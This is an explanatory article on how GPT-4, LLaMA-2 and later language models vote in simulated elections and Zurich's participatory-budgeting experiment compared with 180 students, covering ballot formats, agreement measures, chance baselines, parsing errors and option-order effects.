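# How GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and later language models vote compared with people: ballot format, option order, temperature and preference diversity

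## How a language model casts a vote and how its votes are compared with people's

A language model is a computer program that continues text. To have it vote, researchers describe an election in words, instruct the model to answer as a voter would, and count the answer as one ballot. Each ballot represents a simulated voter, and some researchers call a group of these voters a "silicon sample". Whether the ballots resemble people's ballots depends a good deal on which kind of resemblance researchers measure.

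In *LLM Voting* (2024), Yang, Dailisan and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared language models' votes directly with people's. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2 a ballot on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs across 24 possible city projects, the same ballot that 180 Zurich students had filled in. Both models date from 2023 and newer ones have overtaken them, but studies of current models still follow much the same steps.

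### From instructions to a counted vote

The Zurich team gave the model instructions in two parts. In the first, they told it to vote as a university student in Zurich and, in some runs, added a persona, a short description of one voter's district and interests. In the second, they listed the 24 projects with their number, name, district, category and cost, stated the voting rule, and asked for each choice as a "#" followed by the project's number.

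The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same instructions can produce a different ballot on each run, and the Zurich team collected 180 ballots from 180 runs. Lowering a setting called the sampling temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens, and raising it makes them more random.

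How much a model's answers differ between runs depends on the model and the question. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, described real American survey respondents to two models and asked each model five times how each respondent had voted for president. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of respondents. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did so for 84 to 90%.

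A second program then has to turn the answer into data. The Zurich team used a regular expression, a pattern-matching rule that can pick out each "#" and the number after it. GPT-4's ballots were often easy to process, and one consists of only four project numbers. LLaMA-2 tended to add explanations to its votes. In one ranked ballot that Yang and colleagues reproduce, it also renumbered its choices from 1 to 5, so that a free bathing area, project 7 on the list, appears as "#2", which is the number of a scheme for gardens near train stations. A program that read only the numbers would count this as a vote for the gardens, and the error could look like an odd preference.

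In one prompt from *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), the model must reply with only a number. Qi and colleagues count the first candidate named in the answer and discard answers that name nobody. They discarded under 1% of Llama's answers and none of Claude's.

Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, asked OpenAI models for probabilities instead of a single choice. For each of 3,880 Czech survey respondents, the models filled in a fixed form with the probability that the person voted in the 2021 parliamentary election and, if so, the probability that they voted for each party. Multiplying the two gives a fractional vote for each party, so one simulated respondent can add 0.4 of a vote to one party and 0.2 to another. The fixed form did not ensure plausible answers, as the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61% of the respondents exactly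 zero chance of voting.

### What simulated votes are for

The most obvious use of simulated voters is predicting elections. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a simulation of the American contest between Harris and Trump with about 330,000 simulated voters, one for every thousand real ones. When the descriptions of these voters contained only demographic facts, every state the simulation got wrong was one it gave to Harris but Trump won. Simulating thousands of voters per state did not correct this, because averaging does not remove a lean that all of them share.

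Other researchers want models to stand in for people who do not vote. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested AI representatives for likely abstainers, using data from a budget vote in the Swiss town of Aarau. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, trained models on policy choices made by Brazilian volunteers. They aim to build a personal "digital twin" that could express a citizen's views on far more questions than the citizen has time to study. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), agents in the UOMI Network, an online organisation, already vote on behalf of the holders of its digital tokens, following rules set in advance. An error by such a stand-in is more serious than a bad forecast because it puts a wrong vote in somebody's name.

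AI agents also vote among themselves. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, had agents discuss a problem and settle on an answer. In some runs they decided by vote, using methods modelled on those of the Zurich study. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, built a tutor from four agents that vote on which reply the student receives. Each agent has a different job, such as correcting a misconception or keeping the student motivated.

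There is no human electorate to compare those tutoring agents with, but the ballot format still affected their results. The agent whose job was to make the student reflect won 113 of 236 turns when the agents distributed points, and 43 of 223 when they ranked the replies. Ties that had to be settled by a fixed order of priority explain little of this gap, because they arose in 3% of the points votes and 5% of the ranked votes.

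### One voter, four ballots

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a share of public money will fund. The process began in Brazil in the 1980s, and hundreds of cities now use it. Residents usually propose the projects before voting on them.

Cities differ on what they ask the voter to do. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, the study that collected the 180 students' ballots, list some of the variants: Warsaw has let residents approve up to 15 projects, Strasbourg has given them 5 points to hand out, and Kraków has asked them to rank 3. The Zurich comparison of people and models used four ballot formats:

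- **Approval:** select any number of projects.
- **5-approval:** select exactly five.
- **Cumulative:** distribute 10 points, spread out or piled on a few favourites.
- **Ranked:** select five and put them in order.

One student's answers show what each format records. The last column converts the ranking into points.

| Project | Approval | 5-approval | 10 points | Rank | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
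| Bike Lanes on Seefeldstrasse | ✓ | ✓ | 4 | 1st | 5 |
| Multicultural Festival | ✓ | ✓ | 3 | 2nd | 4 |
| More Night Buses to Oerlikon | ✓ | ✓ | 1 | 3rd | 3 |
| Free Open Badi Space (bathing area) | ✓ | ✓ | 1 | 4th | 2 |
| More Trees in Bellevue | ✓ | ✓ | 1 | 5th | 1 |
| Sustainable Cooking Workshop | ✓ | | | | 0 |
| Car Sharing for Young People | ✓ | | | | 0 |
| Safe Bike Paths around Irchel Park | ✓ | | | | 0 |

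The approval ballot doesn't show which of the eight projects is the favourite. The cumulative ballot shows that the bike lanes and the festival are well ahead of the rest. The ranking puts all five projects in order but loses the size of the gaps. The festival leads the night buses by 3 points to 1 on the cumulative ballot, but only by 4 to 3 once the ranking is converted to points. The students found approval the easiest format to use but recommended it least. Ranking five projects came near the top of their recommendations, which depended mainly on how well a format captured their preferences and hardly at all on ease of use.

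Rankings cannot be added up as they stand, which is why the table has a conversion. Borda's method gives a first place 5 points, a second place 4, and so on down to 1 for a fifth place, with nothing for unranked projects. Suppose a second voter, invented for this example, ranks Safe Bike Paths first, followed by Bike Lanes, More Trees, Night Buses and the Cooking Workshop. The totals for the two voters are:

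- Bike Lanes: 5 + 4 = 9
- Night Buses: 3 + 2 = 5
- Safe Bike Paths: 0 + 5 = 5
- Festival: 4 + 0 = 4
- More Trees: 1 + 3 = 4
- Badi Space: 2 + 0 = 2
- Cooking Workshop: 0 + 1 = 1

Bike Lanes, Night Buses and More Trees would have tied with two votes each if the same two people had cast 5-approval ballots for the same projects.

An aggregation rule then turns the ballots into a result. Most cities fund the projects with the highest totals until the money runs out. A few use the method of equal shares, which assigns each voter an equal part of the budget. The Zurich comparison uses the ranking of all 24 projects by their totals, before any are selected for funding.

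### Two measures and what chance alone would give

To compare two individual ballots, Yang and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, the number of projects the ballots share divided by the number that appear on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The two voters above share three of their five choices and name seven different projects between them, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Their Jaccard distance is one minus that, or 0.57. Similarity falls quickly as ballots diverge, so two ballots of five projects that differ in a single choice score only 4/6, or 0.67.

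For two rankings of all the projects, the measure is Kendall's τ (tau). It takes every possible pair of projects and checks whether the two rankings agree on which of the pair comes first:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *C* is the number of pairs of projects that the two rankings put in the same order, *D* is the number they put in opposite order, and *n* is the number of projects, so the denominator is the total number of pairs. A pair tied in either ranking counts towards neither *C* nor *D*. For example, if people rank four projects as lanes, festival, buses, trees, and a model's ballots produce lanes, trees, festival, buses, the rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two (festival against trees, and buses against trees). τ is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones −1.

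Neither number means much without knowing what blind guessing would score. The baselines in the next two paragraphs are this reference's own calculation.

Two ballots that each list 5 of 24 projects at random have an expected Jaccard similarity of about 0.126, or a distance of 0.874. They share no projects 27% of the time, one project 46% of the time and two projects 23% of the time. The similarity of a single pair is therefore weak evidence. An average over 180 independent pairs varies much less, and would usually fall between 0.11 and 0.14 if the ballots were random.

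For two unrelated rankings of *n* projects without ties, τ averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

which is about 0.146 when *n* is 24. Values between roughly −0.29 and 0.29 thus cannot be told from chance at the usual 5% level. A τ of 0.29 sounds like a modest success. It corresponds to two rankings that agree on about 64% of the 276 pairs of projects, and luck can produce that.

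Beating chance is also weak evidence that a model predicts individual ballots well. If many residents like the same few projects, a model that predicts the same popular ballot for everyone will score well above the chance level of 0.126 without using any information about individual residents. The chance level also depends on the election. Random guessing gets half of all votes right between two candidates, so 85% accuracy in a presidential race can't be compared directly with a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 over 24 projects.

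### Three different things to get right

Individual agreement is how closely a simulated ballot matches the ballot of the person it stands for. Collective agreement is how closely the overall result of the simulated ballots matches that of the human ballots. Preference diversity is how much voters' preferences differ. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose 100 residents each vote for one project, 60 for bike lanes and 40 for a festival. A model that answers "bike lanes" for everyone matches 60 residents and picks the right winner, but its votes show no disagreement. A second model casts 60 votes for bike lanes and 40 for the festival, but assigns all 40 festival votes to residents who wanted bike lanes. It reproduces the result and the spread of opinion exactly, but matches only 20 of the 100 residents.

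The same effect appears in milder form in real data. Majumdar and colleagues compared how simulated and human ballots in the Aarau budget vote ordered pairs of projects. Individual ballots agreed on average in 5.7% of comparisons for the actual vote and 28% for a survey held beforehand. When two proportional aggregation rules selected winners from the ballots, agreement averaged about 70%, since errors in different directions cancel when ballots are added together.

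Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. For the 2020 presidential election, Qi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched about 85% of individual votes and missed the overall Democratic share by 3.1 points. Its errors were larger within each sex. Its Democratic share was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. Claude exaggerated the gap between men and women to about three times its real size, but the two errors largely offset each other in the total. The error among Native American respondents was 13.5 points, though that figure is based on only 89 people. Repeating the question did not help, because the model made the same mistake each time.

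Collective agreement is also weaker evidence when the election is in the past, because the result may be in the model's training data. The best models that Neruda and colleagues tested came within about 2.5 percentage points of the Czech parties' real vote shares on average. But GPT-4.1, when asked directly for the result, was off by only 0.5 points. It had evidently learned the result in training, so a close match at the national level is poor evidence that the simulated voters behave like Czech ones. Neruda and colleagues put more weight on whether the simulation reproduces differences between groups and relationships between parties.

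Diversity is the easiest of the three to mismeasure. It is usually measured as the average Jaccard distance between ballots within a group, and random ballots get a high score of 0.874. One model run 180 times with the same instructions at a high temperature can therefore look like a varied electorate even if its ballots don't reflect different preferences. There is also no single person to check a group against. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) distinguishes a digital twin of one citizen, which researchers can test against that citizen's own choices, from a twin of a political party, which has to combine its members' views without losing the differences among them.

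Which target matters most depends on the use. A forecaster needs an accurate total and can tolerate errors in individual votes, but an absent citizen needs their twin to vote as they would have. A panel of agents needs variety, because voting is of little use if the agents all behave alike. Qiu and Gill deliberately gave their four tutors different roles for this reason.

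## The Zurich experiment with 180 students, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2

In March 2023, 180 students voted on how to spend a fictional city budget in a Zurich experiment on which ballot formats suit voters best. A second study, which first appeared in February 2024, had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 vote on the same projects and compared their votes with the students' ballots. The student experiment wasn't designed with language models in mind, so some of the differences between people and models may come from the conditions under which the students voted.

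### The students' vote

Yang and colleagues recruited the students from the shared participant pool of ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich. Only 16 of the 180 had heard of participatory budgeting, so the online session opened with an explanation and a practice vote in an imaginary city. Each student then named the district of Zurich they felt most connected to and divided 100 points among transport, culture and nature to show how much they cared about each.

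Most of the 24 projects came from proposals to a real programme that Zurich ran in 2022, and the researchers added others so that each combination of four districts, three categories and two costs (5,000 or 10,000 francs) had exactly one project. In the south of the city, for example, the cheap transport project is a series of free bike-fixing workshops, and the expensive one is a car-sharing system for young people. Because every category has the same mix of costs and districts, a preference for transport can't be explained by cost or district. Funding all the projects would cost 180,000 francs, three times the budget.

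The students voted on this list six times, using the four formats that the models later used and two other ways of distributing points. They all used the formats in the same order and saw the projects in the same order, sorted by district and then by category. The software enforced most of the rules. For example, a student could not submit a 10-point ballot that added up to 11.

Each student received a fee for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to 20 francs. The bonus increased with the amount of money the final result gave to the projects the student had selected.

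### The models' vote

For the second study, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the LLaMA-2 model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They chose LLaMA-2 because other researchers could download it to repeat the experiment, and GPT-4 because many people already used it. They point out that companies usually build their models to stay neutral between politicians. A vote on a budget avoided this obstacle.

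The researchers describe the voting instructions as the same ones the students received, but they are only nearly the same. The students' approval ballot said that their vote would be perfectly valid whether they chose many projects or few, and the models' instructions omit this. The models were also asked for a very short explanation, which the students were not asked for at that point. The models had no practice vote, no opening questions about districts and categories, and no software to reject an invalid ballot.

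The Zurich team collected 180 simulated ballots in each condition to match the 180 students, but the equal numbers can mislead. The students' ballots differ because the students hold different views. Without personas, GPT-4 answers the same prompt 180 times, and its ballots differ only because the software draws each token at random, so they are closer to one student's repeated answers than to a poll of 180 students.

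Repeated draws are still useful because they measure what a model tends to answer. With 180 draws, the estimated share of ballots that include a given project is accurate to within about 7 percentage points, 95% of the time. More draws would narrow that margin, but they would not represent more voters. Newer models may vary even less when asked repeatedly, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the test by Qi and colleagues, though that test asked about a presidential vote, which has far fewer possible answers than a ballot of 24 projects.

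The identical prompt also affects the measure of individual agreement. The researchers compared each simulated ballot with the student ballot in the same position on the list, but without personas, nothing connects the two ballots in a pair. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.18 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for LLaMA-2, compared with about 0.13 expected from random ballots. GPT-4's small advantage over chance can only come from favouring projects that many students liked.

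The models were further apart on collective agreement. GPT-4's ranking of the 24 projects had a τ of 0.39 with the students' ranking, more than chance would normally produce. LLaMA-2's was −0.04, no better than a random order. Personas raised all four of these figures, as a later section describes.

### How many projects and how many points

On the approval ballot, where voters could choose any number of projects, the students chose between 2 and all 24, with a median of 10. The number of projects LLaMA-2 chose followed a bell-shaped distribution with a peak near 7, while GPT-4's numbers were more tightly clustered around a median of 5.

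Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that models approve fewer projects and behave more uniformly than people. The uniformity is unsurprising, because every ballot answers the same prompt. The conditions of the vote could explain part of the difference in the number of approvals. The students had read that a long ballot was as good as a short one. They also had a financial reason to approve more projects, assuming the approval round counted towards the bonus, because each extra project could only increase the amount of winning budget on their list. A student who approved all 24 projects would have had a share in the entire 60,000 francs. Most students approved far fewer, so the bonus can't have been their only concern, but it still gave them an incentive to approve more projects that the models didn't have.

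GPT-4 always used exactly the 10 points it was given to distribute, but LLaMA-2 often exceeded the limit. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues reproduce a LLaMA-2 ballot that gives 3 points to a children's festival and 1 or 2 points to each of seven other projects, for a total of 14. The researchers rescaled every points ballot to the same total, so exceeding the limit gave LLaMA-2 no extra influence on the result. The festival's 3 points out of 14, for example, counted as about 2.1 out of 10.

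*LLM Voting: Human Choices and AI Collective Decision-Making* attributes the errors in the point totals to weak numerical reasoning, which is plausible for a model from 2023. The experiment doesn't show that people are better at reaching the required total, because the students' sliders accepted only that total.

### Consistency across ballot formats

A voter's order of preference among projects should stay the same whatever the ballot format. To test whether it did, the Zurich team added up each group's votes under each of the four formats, ranked the projects by their totals, and measured how well the four rankings agreed (τ). The last column of this table converts the average τ into a number of pairs of projects, ignoring ties.

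| Voters | Average τ between formats | Pairs of projects that change order, out of 276 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.81 | about 26 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | about 40 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.45 | about 76 |

The students' ranked ballots agreed best with their other ballots. GPT-4's points ballots agreed best with its other ballots, and LLaMA-2's ranked ballots agreed worst with its others. Yang and colleagues conclude that ballot format influences models more than it influences people. They suggest that points may be better than rankings when models make decisions together.

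Individual students were less consistent than you might expect from the 0.81. They chose their five favourite projects twice, once by selecting them and once by ranking them, and only 41% chose the same five both times. About another 36% changed one project. The students' changes went in different directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the totals. Changes in a model's answers can't cancel out this way, because all 180 ballots come from the same prompt and a new instruction affects every one.

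The students could also remember their earlier votes, so one who had picked the bike lanes on one screen could look for them on the next. The models' prompt contains a single voting instruction, so they had no record of their votes in other formats. This may partly explain GPT-4's lower figure, and a gap of 0.10 is too small to establish that GPT-4's preferences were less stable than the students'. GPT-4 had an easier test in one respect, because it usually approved about five projects even without a limit, which made its approval ballot almost the same task as its 5-approval ballot. By contrast, unrestricted approval spread the students' votes much more evenly over the 24 projects than any other format did.

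LLaMA-2's τ of 0.45 must come from something that changes with the ballot format, not from random variation between runs. When the researchers kept the format fixed and changed the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, each model's rankings still agreed with a τ above 0.8.

The paper reproduces a set of GPT-4 ballots that illustrates how much the model's choices can change with the ballot format. On the approval and points ballots, GPT-4 chose only the same four cycling projects, explaining that a student would want a bike-friendly city. Its 5-approval ballot included three of them. Its ranked ballot included no cycling projects. It put a car-free Sunday festival first and a cooking workshop for children second, and gave reasons about community and education that sound just as sensible. Each ballot is a single random draw, so the set can't be used to measure the size of the effect.

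The ballot format had little effect on which projects the students' votes would fund, which is the result a city would care about. Yang and colleagues calculated the winners for budgets between 10,000 and 50,000 francs. When the projects with the most votes were funded, as is usual, switching formats changed the outcome for an average of 1.7 of the 24 projects. Under the method of equal shares, the average was 1.1. The choice between these two aggregation rules made more difference than the choice of ballot. There is no similar calculation for the models, so it is unclear whether the format would have changed their winners as much as it changed their rankings.

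Later work supports the finding that ballot format affects results. Majumdar and colleagues replayed real elections with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 and found that complex preference ballots gave less consistent results than simple majority votes. None of these models is newer than the two in the Zurich experiment. In 2026, Qiu and Gill tested tutoring agents, which also chose different winners when they ranked replies than when they gave them points.

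### A possible error in reading LLaMA-2's rankings

LLaMA-2's ranked ballots were its least consistent, possibly because of how it numbered its choices. In one ranked ballot that the paper reproduces, LLaMA-2 renumbered its five choices from 1 to 5. The next table shows what a program would record if it read only the number after each "#" in the model's final ranking.

| Rank | Project LLaMA-2 named | Correct number | Number it wrote | Project that would get the points | Points |
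|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Planting Workshops at Oerlikon | 1 | 1 | Planting Workshops at Oerlikon | 5 |
| 2nd | Environmental Film Session for Kids | 9 | 3 | Kid Festival at Leutschenpark | 4 |
| 3rd | Car-free Sunday Festivals | 10 | 4 | Music Studio in Affoltern | 3 |
| 4th | Free Open Badi Space | 7 | 2 | Footpath Gardens around Train Stations | 2 |
| 5th | Bike Lanes on Seefeldstrasse | 17 | 5 | Safe Bike Paths around Irchel Park | 1 |

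Four of the five votes would go to the wrong project. The intended and recorded ballots would have a Jaccard similarity of 1/9, or 0.11, slightly less than the average for two random ballots. The error would also favor projects 1 to 5, which are all in the north of the city and at the top of the list, because every ballot renumbered in this way would add to their totals.

A small share of such ballots would be enough to disturb the result. Each ranked ballot awards 15 points, so 180 ballots award 2,700, an average of 112.5 per project. If a tenth of LLaMA-2's ballots had this fault, they would give projects 1 to 5 an average of 54 points each, most of which should have gone to other projects. On the 5-approval ballot, LLaMA-2 gave almost no votes to the footpath gardens (project 2) and the music studio (project 4). Fifty extra points could lift both from the bottom of the ranking towards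 the middle. If each overtook ten other projects, τ would fall by 0.14.

The ranked ballot could have a large effect on LLaMA-2's average because it is in three of the six pairs that four formats make. All six pairs average 0.45, so if the three with the ranked ballot averaged 0.2, for instance, the other three averaged 0.7, about the same as GPT-4's overall figure. In that case, LLaMA-2 would have had trouble with the ranked ballot rather than with voting consistently in general.

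It is unclear how often LLaMA-2 renumbered its choices. It did not always do so, since the first version of the paper reproduces a different ranked ballot in which all five numbers are correct. Yang and colleagues describe their parser only as a regular expression and mention no check for renumbered ballots. They have released their code and data, and LLaMA-2 usually wrote a project's name beside its number, so matching names to numbers across the 180 ranked ballots would show how often the renumbering happened. Without that check, the ranked-ballot result is weak evidence about LLaMA-2's preferences.

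### What the models favoured by default

Without a persona, the models received only the instruction to vote as a university student in Zurich, so their choices reflect their default preferences. An appendix to the paper compares each project's share of the models' votes with its share of the students' votes. A figure of +100% means the project's share was twice as large among the models as among the students, and −100% means the models gave it almost no votes. These are ten of the 24 projects.

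| Project | Cost (francs) | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Bike Fixing Workshops | 5,000 | +431% | −58% |
| Public Bicycle Moving Trailer | 5,000 | +263% | +237% |
| Bike Lanes on Seefeldstrasse | 5,000 | +173% | +95% |
| Safe Bike Paths around Irchel Park | 5,000 | +141% | +10% |
| Car-free Langstrasse | 10,000 | +114% | +19% |
| Kid Festival at Leutschenpark | 5,000 | −100% | +978% |
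| Environmental Film Session for Kids | 5,000 | −100% | +625% |
| Sustainable Cooking Workshop with Kids | 10,000 | −57% | +186% |
| Free Open Badi Space | 5,000 | −51% | −15% |
| More Trees in Bellevue | 10,000 | −89% | −80% |

GPT-4 favoured transport projects, above all those for cycling. It gave all 16 nature and culture projects a smaller share than the students did. Yang and colleagues list projects 5, 7 and 11 as the bicycle projects that GPT-4 preferred, but project 7 is the free bathing area, which got about half as large a share from GPT-4 as from the students. They probably meant project 17, the bike lanes on Seefeldstrasse. The mistake is still in the published version.

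LLaMA-2 favoured events for children. All three projects with "Kid" or "Kids" in their names did far better with LLaMA-2 than with the students, and GPT-4 gave two of them nothing. Planting trees in Bellevue was more popular with the students than with either model, and it is the project the students' votes would have funded with a budget of only 10,000 francs.

The largest percentages exaggerate the differences, because a moderate number of model votes can make an enormous percentage increase for a project that few students chose. The 978% increase for the children's festival, for example, means that at most 16 of the 180 students voted for it, since LLaMA-2 cast only 180 ballots. The measure is also lopsided, because a project can lose at most 100% of its votes but can gain any percentage.

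Yang and colleagues average the size of these deviations over all 24 projects, get 101.9% for GPT-4 and 141.9% for LLaMA-2, and conclude that GPT-4 is slightly closer to the students. Without the two cheap children's projects, LLaMA-2's average falls to 82% and GPT-4's stays at 102%, which reverses the order. The τ values of 0.39 for GPT-4 and −0.04 for LLaMA-2 are better evidence that GPT-4's result was closer, since a few extreme percentages can't dominate them.

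The researchers suspect that GPT-4 relied on a stereotype of what university students like. Its explanations, which mention students' need for safe cycling, fit that reading. The first version of the paper suggests that LLaMA-2 may associate "kids" with "university students", but the published discussion omits this idea. Running the same ballot with a pensioner or a shopkeeper in place of the student would test both ideas. If GPT-4 still chose the bicycles, the word "student" could not explain the choice.

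These voting patterns are a poor guide to what a current model would choose. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 came out within months of each other but voted in almost opposite ways on children's events, so there is little reason to expect a newer model to match either.

### Whether the models were more careful with money

Yang and colleagues also report that the models preferred cheaper projects and that the students were the least cost-conscious voters. They see cost awareness as an advantage of language models and propose that models could help people consider costs when they vote. The data support a preference for cheaper projects in LLaMA-2, but provide little support for one in GPT-4.

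Each combination of district and category has one cheap project and one expensive one, which makes 12 pairs. In all 12, the cheap project did better with LLaMA-2, relative to its share among the students, than the expensive one did, so the children's events alone can't explain the pattern.

GPT-4's pattern is different, and its apparent preference for cheap projects is probably a preference for cycling. The grid balances cost against category, but in every district the cheap transport project is the one about cycling. GPT-4 favoured the cheap project in all four transport pairs, which a preference for cycling alone would also explain. In seven of the eight nature and culture pairs, the expensive project kept more of its support.

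The students, unlike the models, had a financial reason to vote for expensive projects. Their bonus depended on the total cost of the winning projects they had voted for, so a winner that cost 10,000 francs counted twice as much as one that cost 5,000. Six projects at 10,000 francs each would use up the 60,000-franc budget, so a student who cared only about the bonus would have tried to name five of those six, for a total of 50,000 francs. The models' prompt, which Yang and colleagues print in full, doesn't mention payment. It asks for projects that the voter would personally like to see funded.

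The bonus seems to have had a limited effect. After voting, the students rated how much various considerations had mattered to them, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The average rating was 4.1 for a project's category, 3.3 for its location and only 2.0 for its cost. In the first study, Yang and colleagues also saw no systematic tendency for expensive projects to get more votes. This is hard to reconcile with the later paper, in which the students' votes favour the expensive projects.

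Both statements could be true if a few expensive projects were very popular and the rest were not. But the ratings are the students' own accounts of their motives, and all the students had the same bonus, so we can't tell how they would have voted without it. The experiment therefore can't establish that either model was more careful with public money than people are. It would be fairer to pay the students a flat fee or to describe the bonus to the models as well.

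The bonus gave the students a reason to vote strategically, that is, to vote for something other than their real favourites to get a better result. A student whose favourite project had little chance of winning would earn more by voting for a likely winner. But when students rated how much they had considered a project's chance of winning, the average was 2.0 on the same scale from 1 to 5, so by their own account few thought much about it.

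The models had no comparable choice to make, because they were told to vote according to their preferences and received no forecast of how others would vote and no reward for picking winners. Their ballots are therefore no evidence on whether a language model would vote strategically if it had something to gain. The personas also left out each student's answer about the chance of winning, though they included how much the student cared about district, category and cost.

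## Changing the order and numbering of the options

The order of the options on a ballot, and the numbers or letters that usually label them, should not affect how someone votes if they know what they want. If a model votes differently when only the order or labels change, its votes reflect something other than a preference among the options.

A position effect is a change in votes caused by an option's place in the list. Researchers call it a primacy effect when it favours the options listed first. A label effect is a change caused by the number or letter attached to an option. An ordinary ballot can't separate the two, because the option at the top is also number 1.

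### Separating position from number

On a ballot with four options, the researcher can reverse the whole list, with each option keeping its number, or leave the options in place and reverse only the numbers.

| Place in the list | Original | Order reversed | Numbers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1. Bike lanes | 4. Trees | 4. Bike lanes |
| Second | 2. Festival | 3. Night buses | 3. Festival |
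| Third | 3. Night buses | 2. Festival | 2. Night buses |
| Bottom | 4. Trees | 1. Bike lanes | 1. Trees |

A voter who wants bike lanes chooses them from all three lists. A voter who always takes the top option chooses lanes from the first list, trees from the second and lanes from the third. A voter drawn to the number 1 chooses lanes from the first two lists and trees from the third. All three voters choose lanes from the original list, so the other two lists are needed to distinguish them.

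Many tests reverse the options and renumber them from the top, so if trees had been last, it would become both first and number 1. A voter who favors the top place and a voter who favors the number 1 would both switch to trees. Such a test can show that the presentation of the list affects votes, but not whether position or number is responsible.

### The three lists in Zurich

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 all three versions of the 24-project list, using the 5-approval ballot. Each project apparently kept its number in the reversed list, so the numbers ran from 24 down to 1.

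Reversing the order of the options made about 60% of the pairs of projects swap places in LLaMA-2's ranking (τ = −0.2). Two unrelated rankings could differ this much by chance, so nothing detectable remained of the model's original preferences. Reversing only the numbers changed the ranking less, and two of LLaMA-2's three favourite projects stayed at the top.

Reversing the numbers changed GPT-4's ranking more than reversing the order did, and moved some of its least popular projects up. Agreement with the original ranking fell for both models under both changes. The results suggest that LLaMA-2 was more sensitive to position and GPT-4 to numbering.

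The rise of GPT-4's unpopular projects in the ranking may look larger than it was. On the original list, seven of the 24 projects received a share of GPT-4's votes at least 94% smaller than their share of the students' votes. When several projects have almost no votes, a few extra votes can move one above all the others. Changes near the top would matter more to a city because the top projects get the money.

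It is also unclear why the numbers mattered to GPT-4. The model may have favoured certain numbers, or it may have mismatched projects and numbers when the numbers ran backwards down the page. Its sample 5-approval ballot contains only five numbers, so a reader can't tell an intended choice from a mistake. Asking for the project's name beside each number would help separate the two explanations.

Yang and colleagues found that the models gave convincing reasons for their votes whichever list they had seen. The inconsistency only appeared when the researchers added up the votes.

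### Why the study found no primacy effect

An earlier study found that ChatGPT tended to choose labels near the top of a list, so the Zurich team expected to see the same tendency. To check, they calculated the correlation between the projects' ranks in the result and their numbers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking followed the numbers exactly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

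| Voters and list | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Students, original list | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4, original list | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4, numbers reversed | −0.09 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, order reversed | −0.02 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-2, original list | −0.09 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA-2, numbers reversed | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| LLaMA-2, order reversed | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship. None of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Yang and colleagues conclude that they did not observe a primacy effect.

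The lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence that there was none. The test has only 24 data points, one per project, however many ballots the models cast. At that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, the test would miss it about 70% of the time.

The test also checks only for a steady trend from the top of the list to the bottom. Suppose a model always put the first three projects on the list in its top three places and ranked the other 21 without regard to position. This clear primacy effect could decide where much of the budget went in a real vote, yet the correlation would average only 0.33, which isn't significant. A model that favoured both ends of the list equally would have a correlation of about zero.

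The original list was also sorted by district, with the northern projects at the top, so a preference for northern projects would produce the same correlation as a preference for projects near the top of the list. A dislike of northern projects could cancel out a primacy effect.

Comparing the same projects in two orders avoids this problem, and the results for LLaMA-2 don't suggest primacy. Its correlation rose from −0.09 on the original list to 0.33 on the reversed one. If rank 1 is the most popular project and the projects kept their numbers, low-numbered projects did better after moving to the bottom, which would be a mild preference for later options. This is weak evidence, since both correlations are compatible with zero, but it shows how a model can be highly sensitive to order without favouring the top of the list.

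### How much would have changed anyway

The Zurich experiment did not repeat each model's 180 votes on the same list. Two runs with identical prompts would not produce identical rankings, so some of the change between lists could be ordinary variation between runs.

The τ above 0.8 between neighbouring temperatures gives a rough idea of how large that random variation is. It means that fewer than 28 of the 276 pairs of projects changed order. A plain rerun should normally agree at least as well, because only the random draws change. When the list was reversed, about 166 of LLaMA-2's pairs changed order, which is too many for random variation to explain.

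The effect of option order is less clear for GPT-4 when the options were reversed, because the drop was smaller. A rerun would have taken little effort and shown how much of the drop was due to the order.

### Order effects among people

The Zurich students all saw the projects in the same order, so nobody knows how much the order affected their votes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that order probably affects people too. The students' correlation of 0.10 is not good evidence either way, because it comes from the same weak test.

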